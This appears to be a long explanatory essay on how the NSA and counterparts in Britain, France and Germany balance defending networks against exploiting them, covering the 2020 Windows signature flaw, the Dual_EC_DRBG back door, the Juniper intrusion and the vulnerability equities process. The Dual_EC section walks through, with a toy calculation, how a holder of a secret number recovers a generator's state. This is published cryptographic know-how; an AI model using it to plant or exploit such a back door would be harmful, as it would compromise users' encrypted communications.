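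Curtis Dukes, the last head of the old directorate, promised that its mission would continue. He said his staff had at least helped the responders in every major cyber incident of the previous two years, including the break-ins at the State Department and the Office of Personnel Management, which holds the records of federal employees. Aid expected the defenders to go to the same meetings and do the same work as before. "But it's being demoted," he said. He also suspected that the agency wanted to save money, and thought the plan had received less scrutiny than a big reorganization usually gets. The agency said it had surveyed 4,500 staff, held 120 focus groups and interviewed 100 people inside and outside the agency.

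### The directorate returns

The merged arrangement lasted about three years. In July 2019 General Paul Nakasone, Rogers's successor, announced a Cybersecurity Directorate, which opened on October 1 under Anne Neuberger. She reported directly to him, as the head of the old directorate had reported to earlier directors.

NSA presented the new directorate as a further step towards integration, describing it in a list of questions and answers as an organization that "unifies NSA's foreign intelligence and cyber defense missions". Many outsiders saw it as a retreat from NSA21. A former defence official told Breaking Defense that it was more a return to an older model than a transformation. An intelligence official told the magazine that the merger had eliminated the NSA's main link with industry, especially Silicon Valley, and that many people had criticized Rogers for abolishing the old directorate.

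Both descriptions are partly true. The defenders regained their own chief and name, but the directorate also drew staff from the operations side, including its hackers, and concentrated on turning intelligence into warnings that defenders could use. For example, the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *New NSA unit to monitor cyberattacks* reports that the Department of Homeland Security had begun telling the NSA which banking systems were most vulnerable, such as those that handle large payments between banks. The agency's analysts could then watch for threats to those systems, which an agency without access to foreign networks could not do alone.

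Rick Ledgett, the NSA's deputy director during the merger, told The Cipher Brief in *NSA's New Directorate Expected to Strengthen Offensive Capabilities* that the new body was valuable partly because it set apart the "white hat" mission of helping others secure their networks. His judgment carries some weight because he had served under Rogers. It supports Hayden's view in 2000 that outsiders need to see a distinct defensive organization, but not Recommendation 25, since Neuberger still answered to the head of a spy agency, who also led Cyber Command.

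### A Windows flaw, disclosed

The directorate's first well-known success came three months after it opened. On January 14, 2020, Microsoft patched a flaw that KrebsOnSecurity had written about the day before, and for the first time publicly credited the NSA with reporting a vulnerability.

The flaw was in the way Windows checked digital signatures, which are supposed to prove that a program or website comes from a known source. A company that vouches for others' identities has a secret number, d, and publishes a point on a mathematical curve, Q. It computes

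Q = d × G

where G is a standard starting point. Nobody can feasibly work back from Q to d, so only the company can sign with it. Windows made sure that a certificate carried the right Q, but allowed the certificate to specify its own starting point. A forger could therefore set the starting point to Q itself and the secret number to 1, because Q = 1 × Q. Windows then treated the forger's signature as the trusted company's.

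The NSA found a Windows flaw that would have been useful for spying. Attackers could have used it to disguise malicious programs as legitimate software and, in some conditions, to read encrypted web traffic. The NSA took the flaw through the government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose, and told Microsoft. MIT Technology Review's *The NSA found a dangerous flaw in Windows* called the decision a victory for the new directorate. Neuberger told reporters that the agency had long reported flaws but had never let companies name it as the source, which made it hard for anyone to trust it. The NSA allowed the credit this time to change that.

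People who want defenders close to spies often use the case of the Windows flaw that the NSA found and Microsoft patched in 2020, and it gives them some support. Defenders inside a spy agency disclosed a flaw that their colleagues could have used. The skills that a signals intelligence agency collects, especially in cryptography, would also lead someone to look for such an error. But the public accounts don't credit the spying side with the discovery. *Microsoft Patches Windows Vuln Discovered by the NSA* (Dark Reading, 2020) reports that the agency's experts examine software the government plans to use, and that they found this flaw during such an evaluation. A separate agency with equally good cryptographers could have done the same.

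Outsiders don't know how long the NSA had the flaw, either. Ziring, the directorate's technical director, wrote in *A Very Important Patch Tuesday* that the agency had shared it "quickly and responsibly", but the NSA declined to say when it had found it. ASIS International's *Prioritizing a Patch* (2020) contrasts the case with EternalBlue, a tool that exploited another Windows flaw for more than five years before the agency told Microsoft. The newer case is evidence for the NSA's defenders, but the agency chose to publicize it, whereas EternalBlue, which is evidence against them, came out through a leak.

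### Five mission centers

The Cybersecurity Directorate kept its place for seven years. In June 2026 President Trump signed a policy naming the NSA's director as national manager for national security systems, the networks that carry classified and military information (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*). NSA directors have held that role since 1990, so the policy confirmed that the head of a spy agency would keep supervising the defence of the government's most sensitive computers.

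Three months later Rudd told his staff that five mission centers, each with its own chief, would replace the existing directorates. The centers cover China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak reported that the elite hacking group Tailored Access Operations was expected to go to global intelligence. The defenders and the hackers would then have different chiefs, as they did before 2016. But the purpose was to get intelligence to the battlefield faster, and the sources who described the plan did not mention concern about the defenders' independence.

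When the news came out, the NSA had not decided, or would not say, what would become of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, through which it works with companies. This may matter more for trust than the name at the top of the organization chart, since the center is the part of the agency that companies meet. Rudd started a 30-day clock and wanted the centers fully working by January 2027. *Trump's Spy Agency 'Begging' Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul* (Francis, 2026) cites a former official who said the director had admitted not knowing how to carry out the changes and would make "reversible decisions" in case they were wrong. By November the agency was also running a recruitment campaign, according to Intelligence Online's *En parallèle de sa réorganisation, la NSA relance ses embauches* (2026).

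The announcement also prompted criticism of NSA21. Matishak found that it still angers current and former officials, who consider it a failure that left the agency with more bureaucratic confusion. A former official quoted by Francis said the wider effort remained unfinished ten years on, though the agency had declared the new structure fully operational in December 2017. NSA21 had separated the hackers who write tools from those who use them, but the agency appeared to reunite them in July 2026 when it restored the Tailored Access Operations name.

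These complaints are weaker evidence for Recommendation 25 than they seem. The officials object to confusion, not to spies blocking patches or taking the defenders' money. A badly run merger would produce the same complaints even if combining the missions were a good idea. Every reorganization also disrupts work, whatever its design, because staff spend months finding out whom to ask. Nakasone, who created the directorate that Rudd is replacing, called the new overhaul "probably necessary" but said that everything depended on how the agency carried it out (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'*).

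### Britain: inside the spy agency, with its own front door

Britain kept its defenders inside its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, and gave them a public identity. Chancellor George Osborne announced the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in November 2015, and it began work in October 2016, while the NSA was merging its offensive and defensive sides. The NCSC combined GCHQ's information security arm with several smaller bodies from elsewhere in government. Osborne argued that companies needed a single place to go for advice, and that a centre reporting to GCHQ's director could draw on expertise the agency had to keep secret.

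The centre got its own chief executive, Ciaran Martin, and offices in central London, away from GCHQ's headquarters in Cheltenham. It also invited companies to lend it staff part-time. The British thus separated defenders from spies in ways outsiders would notice, but kept the two connected internally. This is close to what Hayden had wanted in 2000.

The best evidence for the arrangement is a flaw called BlueKeep, which Microsoft credited the NCSC with reporting in May 2019, eight months before it first credited the NSA with reporting any flaw. BlueKeep let an attacker take over older Windows computers over a network without anyone clicking on a link, and a program using it could have spread from machine to machine. Microsoft considered it serious enough to patch Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting years before. Few flaws would be more useful to a spy agency, and GCHQ's defenders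 reported it to Microsoft. As with the NSA's disclosure, one case is not evidence about the flaws that GCHQ kept.

The centre also asked hosting companies to take down fraudulent websites that imitated banks and government departments. By its own count, Britain's share of the world's phishing sites fell from over 5% in mid-2016 to about 3% at the end of 2017. This is a good result, but it owed little to GCHQ, because a civilian office could send the same requests.

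In November 2018, a proposal to let police and spies read encrypted messages put more strain on the arrangement. Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, and Crispin Robinson, GCHQ's technical director for codebreaking, published it on the legal website Lawfare. A messaging company usually controls the list of devices that receive a conversation. Levy and Robinson suggested that, with legal authority, the company could add an official to the list and stop the app from telling the users. The messages would still be encrypted, but the official could read them too.

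In May 2019 Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp were among 47 companies, organizations and experts who signed an open letter against the idea. They argued that users would no longer be able to rely on an app to tell them whom they were talking to. Levy replied that he had meant the proposal as a starting point for discussion. Its byline still cast doubt on the defenders' independence, because it showed that the country's best-known defensive engineer had helped a codebreaker design a way to listen in.

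Yet Microsoft signed the letter in the same month that it credited the NCSC with reporting BlueKeep. Companies evidently can work with a spy agency's defenders on a patch while opposing the agency on surveillance. The British experience suggests that companies trust an agency on some subjects and not others, whereas Clarke and colleagues had treated trust as something an agency either has or lacks.

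In February 2025, after press reports of a secret British order demanding access to users' data, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud storage from customers in Britain. The next month a security researcher, Alec Muffett, noticed that the NCSC had taken down a page advising lawyers and others at high risk to turn that feature on. The NCSC may have removed the page because new customers in Britain could no longer follow the advice. But it made no known public objection to the order, which came from the interior ministry.

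### France: defenders who answer to the prime minister

France put its cyber defenders outside the intelligence services. It created the cyber agency ANSSI in July 2009, a year after a defence white paper called for one, and placed it in an office that serves the prime minister, while the foreign intelligence service belongs to the defence ministry and the domestic one to the interior ministry.

A 2018 French government review of cyber defence contrasted the French model with that of the United States and Britain, which concentrate much of their cyber capability in the intelligence agencies. It argued that keeping attack and defence apart makes companies readier to accept the state's help with their networks and better protects civil liberties. Companies' acceptance matters to ANSSI because a law of December 2013 allowed the government to impose security rules on operators of vital services,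 such as power and transport companies, and to make them report serious incidents. These companies would have more reason to resist if the inspectors worked for an intelligence agency.

In France, the defenders took the other side on encryption. In 2016 the interior minister, Bernard Cazeneuve, and his German counterpart were pressing for European rules to make encrypted messaging services cooperate with investigators. That summer the newspaper Libération published a note in which ANSSI's director, Guillaume Poupard, warned that forcing companies to build in back doors would weaken security for everyone. He could tell other parts of the government this because he didn't work for any of them. The contrast is what Recommendation 25 would lead one to expect, though two men's opinions don't prove a rule, and Levy and Robinson denied that their method was a back door.

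ANSSI handled an attack on the broadcaster TV5Monde well. In April 2015 hackers took the station's channels off the air, and the agency's engineers investigated and helped rebuild the network. Two years later they gave a technical account of the attack at a French security conference, sharing more than spy agencies usually do about what they find in a victim's computers.

The separation is not complete, however, and the French have had to rebuild some of the links it cut. The same 2013 law allows state services, under conditions set by the prime minister, to enter the computers behind a serious attack to understand it and stop its effects. After the 2018 review, the government also set up a coordination centre where ANSSI, the intelligence services and the military's cyber command compare what they know about attackers. The American panel said this sharing must survive a split. France needed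 a standing body to get it, and outsiders can't tell how much the intelligence services withhold there.

### Germany: a separate office under a minister with both interests

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) began inside the foreign intelligence service. The service's cipher office, which had protected government communications, took on computer security more broadly in 1989. Parliament made it an independent office under the interior ministry from January 1991. The government wanted a civilian body that could also advise companies and the public, who by then depended on computers too. Otto Leiberich, who had run the cipher office, became the BSI's first president.

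The law that created the BSI gave it the task of supporting the police and the domestic intelligence agencies in certain cases, in addition to its defensive work. This led to the most damaging dispute over its role. In March 2015 the news site Netzpolitik reported on internal documents which indicated that BSI staff had helped the federal police with software for secretly searching suspects' computers, although the office had publicly denied taking part. The denial probably gave companies more reason to hesitate about reporting break-ins than the help itself did.

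After the BSI moved out of the intelligence service, it still answered to officials who wanted access to other people's computers. The interior minister is responsible for the BSI, the federal police and the domestic intelligence service. In 2017 the ministry added ZITiS, an office to develop surveillance tools for the security agencies. Germany therefore has inside a ministry the conflict that the Americans had inside the NSA. Recommendation 25 had the same weakness, since the defense secretary would have overseen both the NSA and the new agency.

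The minister's influence showed in a case unrelated to spying. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the BSI warned against using antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The courts upheld the warning. Documents obtained by the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk and the magazine Der Spiegel later showed that the office had coordinated it with the ministry, and critics said politics had shaped what should have been a technical judgment. The warning may well have been right, but the BSI's advice is more useful to companies if they believe engineers decide what it contains.

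Germany's governing coalition, formed in 2021, promised to make the BSI more independent and to require all government bodies to report software flaws to it. The reporting requirement would have put the BSI in a stronger position than its American, British or French counterparts, because the police and intelligence agencies could no longer have kept flaws to themselves. The coalition collapsed in November 2024 before changing the law.

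## Dual_EC_DRBG, the encryption standard with a suspected NSA back door

Dual_EC_DRBG is a standard method of generating random numbers. The NSA gave it to NIST in the 2000s. Anyone who knew a certain secret number could predict the method's output, and the NSA had chosen the values on which that number depends. Many cryptographers believe the agency kept the number for itself. Outsiders already suspected a back door in the standard when the NSA merged its advisers with its codebreakers.

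### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use random numbers to create a secret key for the session. An eavesdropper who can guess those numbers can work out the key and read everything without breaking the cipher. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, far too many to try. If a faulty generator can produce only four billion of them, a desktop computer could try them all.

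*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes how computers generate random numbers. The computer collects a little true randomness from unpredictable physical events, and a program called a pseudorandom number generator uses it to produce as many numbers as the software needs. The program keeps a secret number, called its state, and updates it at each step by a fixed rule, so anyone who learns the state can compute every later number.

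Some of the numbers are public. The bank's computer may send one openly to mark a connection as new, then use the next to make its secret key. Because an eavesdropper always sees part of the output, the output must not help her find the generator's state.

### How a hidden number opens the generator

Dual_EC_DRBG works with points on an elliptic curve, the set of pairs of numbers that satisfy a certain equation. Adding two points gives another point on the curve, and s × Q means the point Q added to itself s times. The standard has two public points, P and Q. From its secret state s, the generator computes

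output = x-coordinate of s × Q

next state = x-coordinate of s × P

Nobody can feasibly work back from s × Q to s, which is the same problem that protects the signing keys in the Windows case. But there is always a number e for which P = e × Q, and someone who knows e can multiply the output point by it:

e × (s × Q) = s × (e × Q) = s × P

That gives her the next state, and she never has to find s.

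The same thing happens with small numbers if powers replace multiples and each result is the remainder after division by 23. Let Q = 5 and e = 6, so P = 5^6 = 8. If the state is 15, the output is 5^15 = 19 and the next state is 8^15 = 2. The holder of e sees only the 19, computes 19^6 and also gets 2. She can now run the generator herself to get the next output, 5^2 = 2, the next state, 8^2 = 18, and the output after that, 5^18 = 6. Without e, she would have to find which power of 5 gives 19. That takes at most 22 tries here, but on the real curve the numbers have up to 78 digits and no known method would finish in a practical amount of time.

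The real generator also drops the first 16 of the 256 bits in each output, but this adds little protection. In the example, every number fits into five binary digits, and 19 is 10011. If the generator drops the first digit, it publishes 0011, or 3, and the holder of e knows that the full number was 3 or 19. Since 3^6 = 16 and 19^6 = 2, the next state must be 16 or 2. The generator would next publish 3 from state 16 or 2 from state 2, so when the holder sees a 2, she knows the state is 2. With 16 bits missing, there are 2^16 = 65,536 possibilities instead of two, which a computer can check in seconds.

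### How it became a standard

NIST had relied on the NSA's advice since the 1970s. The NSA strengthened the Data Encryption Standard against an attack that academic cryptographers had not yet discovered, but it also pushed for a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break by trying every key. Later laws required NIST to consult the NSA on standards for the government's unclassified computers.

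From 2003, NIST and the NSA worked together on random number generators in an industry committee, X9, and NIST then turned much of the result into its own standard. The NSA contributed two of the four generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. Its supporters justified the slowness by saying the generator rested on a well-studied mathematical problem. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time. John Kelsey, one of the two NIST staff named as authors of the standard, left a note in a draft asking someone, perhaps "one of the NSA guys", to check a passage beyond his competence.

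In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key, and whoever holds that private key can work out e. The designers could instead have derived Q so that nobody had the private key, but Johnson wrote that "NSA kyboshed this idea" and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

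In 2005 a Microsoft cryptographer, Niels Ferguson, told the X9 committee about the possible back door. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to pass government certification. NIST added an appendix explaining how users could generate their own points but advised them not to, and its certification tests accepted only the NSA's points.

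In early 2006, researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that Dual_EC_DRBG's output was slightly uneven, which should have disqualified it. The obvious repair was to drop many more bits. That would also have closed the back door, since publishing only 128 of the 256 bits would leave the holder of e with 2^128 possibilities to try. NIST published the standard in June without the repair. By then the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had adopted the generator. The US delegation had objected to ISO's entire draft in 2003 and supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC_DRBG with the NSA's points.

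Shumow and Ferguson gave the public warning in August 2007, in a short conference talk, *On the Possibility of a Back Door*. They showed how someone with e could recover the state, and objected that the standard did not explain how Q was derived. That November, the security writer Bruce Schneier brought the warning to a wider audience in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* and told readers not to use the generator. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers, and kept the standard.

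### The leaked documents and the payment to RSA

On September 5, 2013, The New York Times, ProPublica and The Guardian reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to the Times, NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness and had privately called its campaign to get the standard adopted "a challenge in finesse". According to an NSA budget document, the aims of a program called SIGINT Enabling included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influencing standards.

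NIST told people to stop using the generator within days and removed it from the draft of a revised standard in 2014. Dozens of certified products included the generator, although most cryptographers had assumed that nobody used it. It was also the default in BSAFE, a software library that the security company RSA sold to other developers. As the cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013), RSA was now warning customers not to use its own default. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default. RSA denied that it had ever agreed to weaken its products.

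### What is proved and what is inferred

Mathematically, e must exist, and whoever made Q could have known it. Experiments have shown that someone with e could break real connections. Nobody outside the NSA knows the e for the official points, so Bernstein and colleagues, working with other researchers, replaced those points in four software libraries with points of their own. Using a cluster of 16 processors, they broke a connection made with one version of BSAFE in about two seconds. Another version exposed less of each output, leaving 2^32 possibilities to check, so the same cluster needed up to 64 minutes.

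Nobody has published e or shown that the NSA used it, so the claim that the agency kept the number is an inference from the secrecy about Q, the certification rule, the payment and the leaked documents. The NSA's objection to a safer way of making Q is probably the strongest evidence, because an agency that didn't want the key would have lost nothing by accepting the safer method. The NSA's wish to protect existing devices doesn't explain the objection well. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer who later reviewed the episode for NIST, pointed out that two devices can communicate while using different generators, so the standard could have allowed other points without disturbing any product already in use.

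Among the experts on that review, Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, thought the standard almost certainly contained a back door, and Edward Felten of Princeton thought it highly likely. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs that either agency had deliberately tried to undermine the generator's security.

The NSA has never said whether it kept e. The fullest account from its side came from Dickie George, technical director of its defensive directorate when NIST adopted the standard. He told a conference in May 2014 that the NSA had wanted the generator for its own use, that he hadn't expected anyone else to choose something so slow, and that others had been free to pick their own points. His account doesn't fit well with the certification rule or the reported payment to RSA. George also said nobody had met his challenge to substitute their own points and recover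 the numbers in practice, although Bernstein and the others had posted their results the month before. He may still have been sincere, because the NSA's spies could have kept e without telling its defenders.

In early 2015 Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA research director, wrote in a mathematics journal that the agency should have stopped supporting the generator once researchers found the possible trapdoor. He did not say whether the trapdoor was real. The mathematician Peter Woit reported in *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II* that, according to an NSA spokesperson, Wertheimer had retired before submitting the article, so his regret was not an official admission.

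### The changed lock at Juniper

Defenders of such a back door could argue that it harms nobody else, since only the holder of e can use it. The NSA calls this idea "nobody but us". Rivest thought the generator was designed to be closed to foreign adversaries as long as the NSA kept e secret. But an intruder can tamper with the products that contain the back door, as a break-in at Juniper Networks showed.

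Juniper sold devices that encrypt traffic between offices. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reconstructed what happened from dozens of versions of the devices' software. In 2008 Juniper added Dual_EC_DRBG with its own Q instead of the NSA's. It later said the devices were safe because they passed the output through a second generator, which would have hidden it. But a programming error kept the second generator from running, and the laboratory that certified the product did not notice. The same release also lengthened, from 20 bytes to 32, the random numbers that the devices sent unencrypted, which was enough to expose a full output.

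By September 2012 an intruder had replaced the Q in Juniper's source code. The intruder presumably knew the matching e and could read the traffic of Juniper's customers, which included US government offices. The new output looked just as random, so no outside test of the devices would have revealed the change. Juniper found it only in December 2015. Checkoway and colleagues then bought one of the devices, installed their own Q and decrypted its connections using only recorded traffic.

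Their evidence shows that keeping e secret is not enough to protect a back door. The intruder didn't need to steal a key, because replacing one number in the software, Q, made the back door work with the intruder's own key. Adding a back door to a product that had none would have required much larger changes, with more risk of discovery. The evidence doesn't show that the NSA had any part in Juniper's choice of generator, or that anyone knew the e that went with Juniper's original Q. But if the NSA promoted the generator to help its spying, it spread a design that made this kind of attack on American users easier.

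### What NIST changed

NIST asked its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to examine how the generator got into the standard. The committee's report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), advised NIST to hire more cryptographers and to make sure it could reject the NSA's advice. Felten, one of the seven experts whose assessments the committee drew on, wrote that NIST had deferred to the NSA when it should have used its own judgment. NIST staff told the experts that they should have asked whether to standardize anything that could have a trapdoor, rather than whether this generator had one.

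NIST was legally separate from the NSA. It belongs to the Commerce Department, does no spying, and had the final say over its own standards. But it could not use that authority on a subject that only the NSA's staff understood. The episode is therefore also a reason not to expect too much from the proposal to move the defenders out of the NSA, unless the new agency had enough experts of its own to question the NSA.

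Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, described new rules for NIST. The agency would name NSA staff as authors when they had helped write a standard, instead of listing them in the acknowledgements. It would accept NSA-designed algorithms only after public review, and it would answer every public comment in public. NIST finalized the revised process in March 2016. NIST still had to consult the NSA, however, and Woit noted that NIST's 2015 draft reported no change to the memorandum governing relations between the two agencies. Kelsey thought the new procedures were mostly not enough to prevent a repeat. He put more hope in a change of culture at NIST, a different relationship with the NSA and more independent expertise.

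### Suspicion at ISO

Kelsey also said that NIST would encourage the NSA to take its designs to conferences and standards bodies, and gave as examples Simon and Speck, two ciphers the NSA had published in 2013 for small devices such as sensors. When the agency proposed them to ISO, experts from allied countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, resisted. Some suspected that the NSA knew how to break them, and others complained that it had disclosed too little of its analysis. In 2017 the NSA withdrew the weaker versions, and in 2018 the ISO group responsible for encryption dropped the proposal.

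Nobody had found a way to break the full ciphers, and they had no unexplained points like P and Q. The objectors were reacting largely to who had designed them. If the ciphers were as good as the NSA said, its defenders lost a chance to improve the security of cheap devices because of what people believed its spies had done. But the damage was limited. Another ISO committee adopted both ciphers for radio identification tags, and Kostyuk and Landau, writing in the Harvard National Security Journal, call it an impressive success that people kept using NIST's cryptographic standards despite the distrust.

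## How governments decide whether to fix or keep a software flaw

The NSA probably designed the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG. Much more often, the agency's staff find a flaw that a software maker left by accident, and the government must decide whether to tell the maker. The United States and Britain have published their procedures for making this decision. The American procedure gives a vote to departments that do no spying. In Britain, the intelligence agencies decide, but their defenders chair the process. Both procedures depend on a guess about how likely someone else is to find the same flaw, and AI tools that search code for flaws are making the old guesses unreliable.

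### The American procedure, step by step

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process dates from February 2010, but agencies made little use of it until 2014. That year researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, and the NSA had to deny that it had known about the flaw and kept it secret. The White House then revived the process under its cybersecurity coordinator, Michael Daniel. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) reports that demands for openness grew after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA attack tools, and that the Trump administration published the process's charter in response.

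Suppose an NSA engineer finds the flaw in the router's login page. Under the U.S. government's charter, the flaw must enter the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known, meaning the maker is unaware of it and nobody has published it. The NSA submits a description, a list of affected products and a recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it.

The submission goes to an executive secretariat, run by the NSA, that circulates papers, arranges discussions and keeps the records. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and any agency with a stake in the flaw has five business days to agree or object. An agency that objects then has seven business days to reach a compromise with the NSA. If they fail, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, or sooner in an emergency.

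Ten departments and offices sit on the board: the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury, the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The Defense Department's delegation includes the NSA's spies and defenders, as well as Cyber Command. An official on the National Security Council staff directs the process.

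The charter lists the questions that members should consider. For the router, the defensive questions include how many offices use it, what an attacker could do with it, how likely an attacker is to discover the flaw, and whether the maker would issue a patch that people would install. The intelligence questions include how valuable the intelligence is, whether the NSA could get it another way, and whether disclosure would expose the agency's methods. Members also consider how American companies and foreign governments would react if they learned that the United States had known about the flaw. The charter assigns no weights to these questions, so two members could give the same answers and still vote differently.

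The board tries to reach consensus and, if it can't, decides by majority vote. An agency that loses can contest the result through the National Security Council's committees, up to the president. The Commerce Department can therefore vote and appeal, but it cannot block the NSA on its own.

If the board chooses disclosure, the agency should tell the software's maker within seven business days where possible. If it chooses secrecy, it must reconsider the flaw every year. It can also choose an option in between, such as telling offices how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, warning allied governments secretly or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

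Some flaws never reach the board. Agencies do not have to submit misconfigured equipment or products designed without security. They may also skip review for flaws that they learn of through incident response or outside researchers and intend to disclose quickly. More controversially, a contract or an agreement with a foreign partner can prevent disclosure, and a classified annex covers certain sensitive operations.

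Since December 2019, U.S. law has also required the director of national intelligence to send the congressional intelligence committees a classified annual count of the flaws that agencies submitted and of those they disclosed to each maker. Agencies must also report changes in how they decide which flaws to submit. A short public appendix gives the total number of flaws disclosed and how many of those are known to have been patched.

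### Britain's version

GCHQ (2018) published its procedure a year after the Americans published theirs, and acknowledged that it sometimes keeps a flaw secret because it judges that doing so serves the country better. A panel of technical specialists from the intelligence agencies considers the flaw first. Cases that need more discussion go to GCHQ's Equity Board, whose chair usually comes from the NCSC, GCHQ's defensive arm. The NCSC's chief executive heads an oversight committee and can refer exceptional cases to GCHQ's director and the foreign secretary. According to IT Pro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*, disclosure is the default, and officials review every decision within twelve months.

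The defenders therefore have more formal power in Britain than in the United States, but nearly everyone involved works in intelligence. In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, welcomed the publication but complained that so many of those involved work in intelligence. Other departments may join the Equity Board "as required", but the published procedure doesn't name them. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which also oversees the agencies' surveillance, provides some outside scrutiny. IPCO's *The Equities Process* lists preventing terrorism and identifying people who sexually exploit children as reasons for keeping a flaw.

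Ian Levy of the NCSC defended keeping the decision inside GCHQ. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, he argued that if the NCSC were independent, the spies would still look for flaws, but the defenders would be less likely to see them or have a say. This is a serious objection to splitting the missions, but the American board is a partial counterexample. The Department of Homeland Security votes on it without belonging to the NSA, though it sees only the flaws that agencies submit.

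The British also exempt some flaws from review, including those in products their makers no longer support and those an ally has already reviewed and shared. If the NSA keeps a flaw and passes it to GCHQ, the British may use it without asking whether a patch would be better for British users. According to Townsend in SecurityWeek, flaws that outsiders report to the NCSC are also exempt, but the NCSC promises to disclose all of them. Without that promise, a researcher who reported the router flaw might be giving it to the spies.

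### What the published figures leave out

In 2015 the NSA announced that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws in products made or used in the United States that had gone through its internal review. Makers had already fixed some of the rest, and the agency had kept the others secret for national security. The figure doesn't show when the agency disclosed the flaws, and the agency may have used some of them for years first.

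The newest public figures are in ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which covers the year to September 2023. The government disclosed 39 flaws that year. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 had first been submitted in earlier years, so a decision to keep a flaw isn't always permanent. Senator Ron Wyden released the appendix in early 2025, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

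The number of flaws the government kept is missing. If agencies submitted 32 new flaws that year, the 29 disclosures would be 91%, in line with the NSA's old figure. If they submitted 290, the share would be 10%. The total also counts a trivial bug in an obscure program the same as a flaw that gives access to every Windows computer, so even a high percentage might not reflect the few decisions that matter most.

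The government could not report how many of the 39 flaws had been patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. Under the charter, an agency should alert the secretariat when a software maker is too slow to act, which is hard to do without checking whether the maker has acted. This gap fits Biber's point that agencies neglect work their overseers cannot measure, although the makers' public notices would supply much of the information.

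### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

If nobody else would ever find the router flaw, the NSA could use it for years without anyone else attacking through it. If a foreign intelligence service will find it next month, every month after that in which the NSA doesn't report the flaw leaves American offices open to attack. A friendly researcher could also find it and report it to the maker, and then the public would get a patch and the NSA would lose its access.

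If others have a constant chance r of finding the flaw in any year, the chance that they find it within t years is

1 − (1 − r)^t

The best-known estimates of r both date from 2017 and differ by a factor of about three. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, obtained from a private group that finds flaws and builds attacks. They checked which flaws had since become public and found that outsiders had discovered about 5.7% of a given stock after a year. On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure. Defense Daily's *RAND Study Finds Zero-Day Software Vulnerabilities Have A Lifespan of Almost Seven* reported this as a reason why stockpiling could be reasonable.

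In *Taking Stock*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws for duplicate reports, mostly in the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android phone system. They estimated that 15 to 20% of flaws were found independently at least twice within a year.

At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, others have a 1 − 0.943^3 = 16% chance of finding a flaw that the government holds for three years. At 17% a year, which is within the Harvard range, the chance is 1 − 0.83^3 = 43%. A board member could reasonably keep a valuable flaw if the chance is 16% but disclose it if the chance is 43%.

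The formula is a simplification because it assumes a constant chance of discovery each year. At 5.7% a year, flaws would last about 17 years on average, but RAND's average is 6.9 years, which implies a chance nearer 13.5% a year, or 35% over three years. RAND calculated the two figures differently from the same data, and quoting only the 5.7% makes secrecy look safer than the study as a whole does.

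The studies also covered different kinds of flaws. RAND's exploits came from specialists who sought flaws that others would miss, so they probably resemble the NSA's holdings more closely. But RAND's method counts only discoveries that became public, and a foreign spy agency would have kept its discoveries secret. The Harvard flaws came from popular products that many people search, often for cash rewards, so two people are more likely to find the same flaw. But makers fixed many of those flaws within months, which left less time for a second discovery than if a government had kept them secret.

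The risk is also much greater for a whole stock of flaws than for one. If an agency holds 50 flaws for a year and others have a 5.7% chance of finding each one, it should expect them to find about three, and the chance that they find at least one is 95%. The board considers flaws one at a time, so it could judge each risk acceptable even when the total is unacceptable.

### How AI changes the odds

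Developers of widely used software said in 2026 that they were getting many more duplicate bug reports. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who works on the security of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. Tarreau said bug reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, and most were now correct. He also said that every day, different people were finding the same bug with AI tools, which had never happened before.

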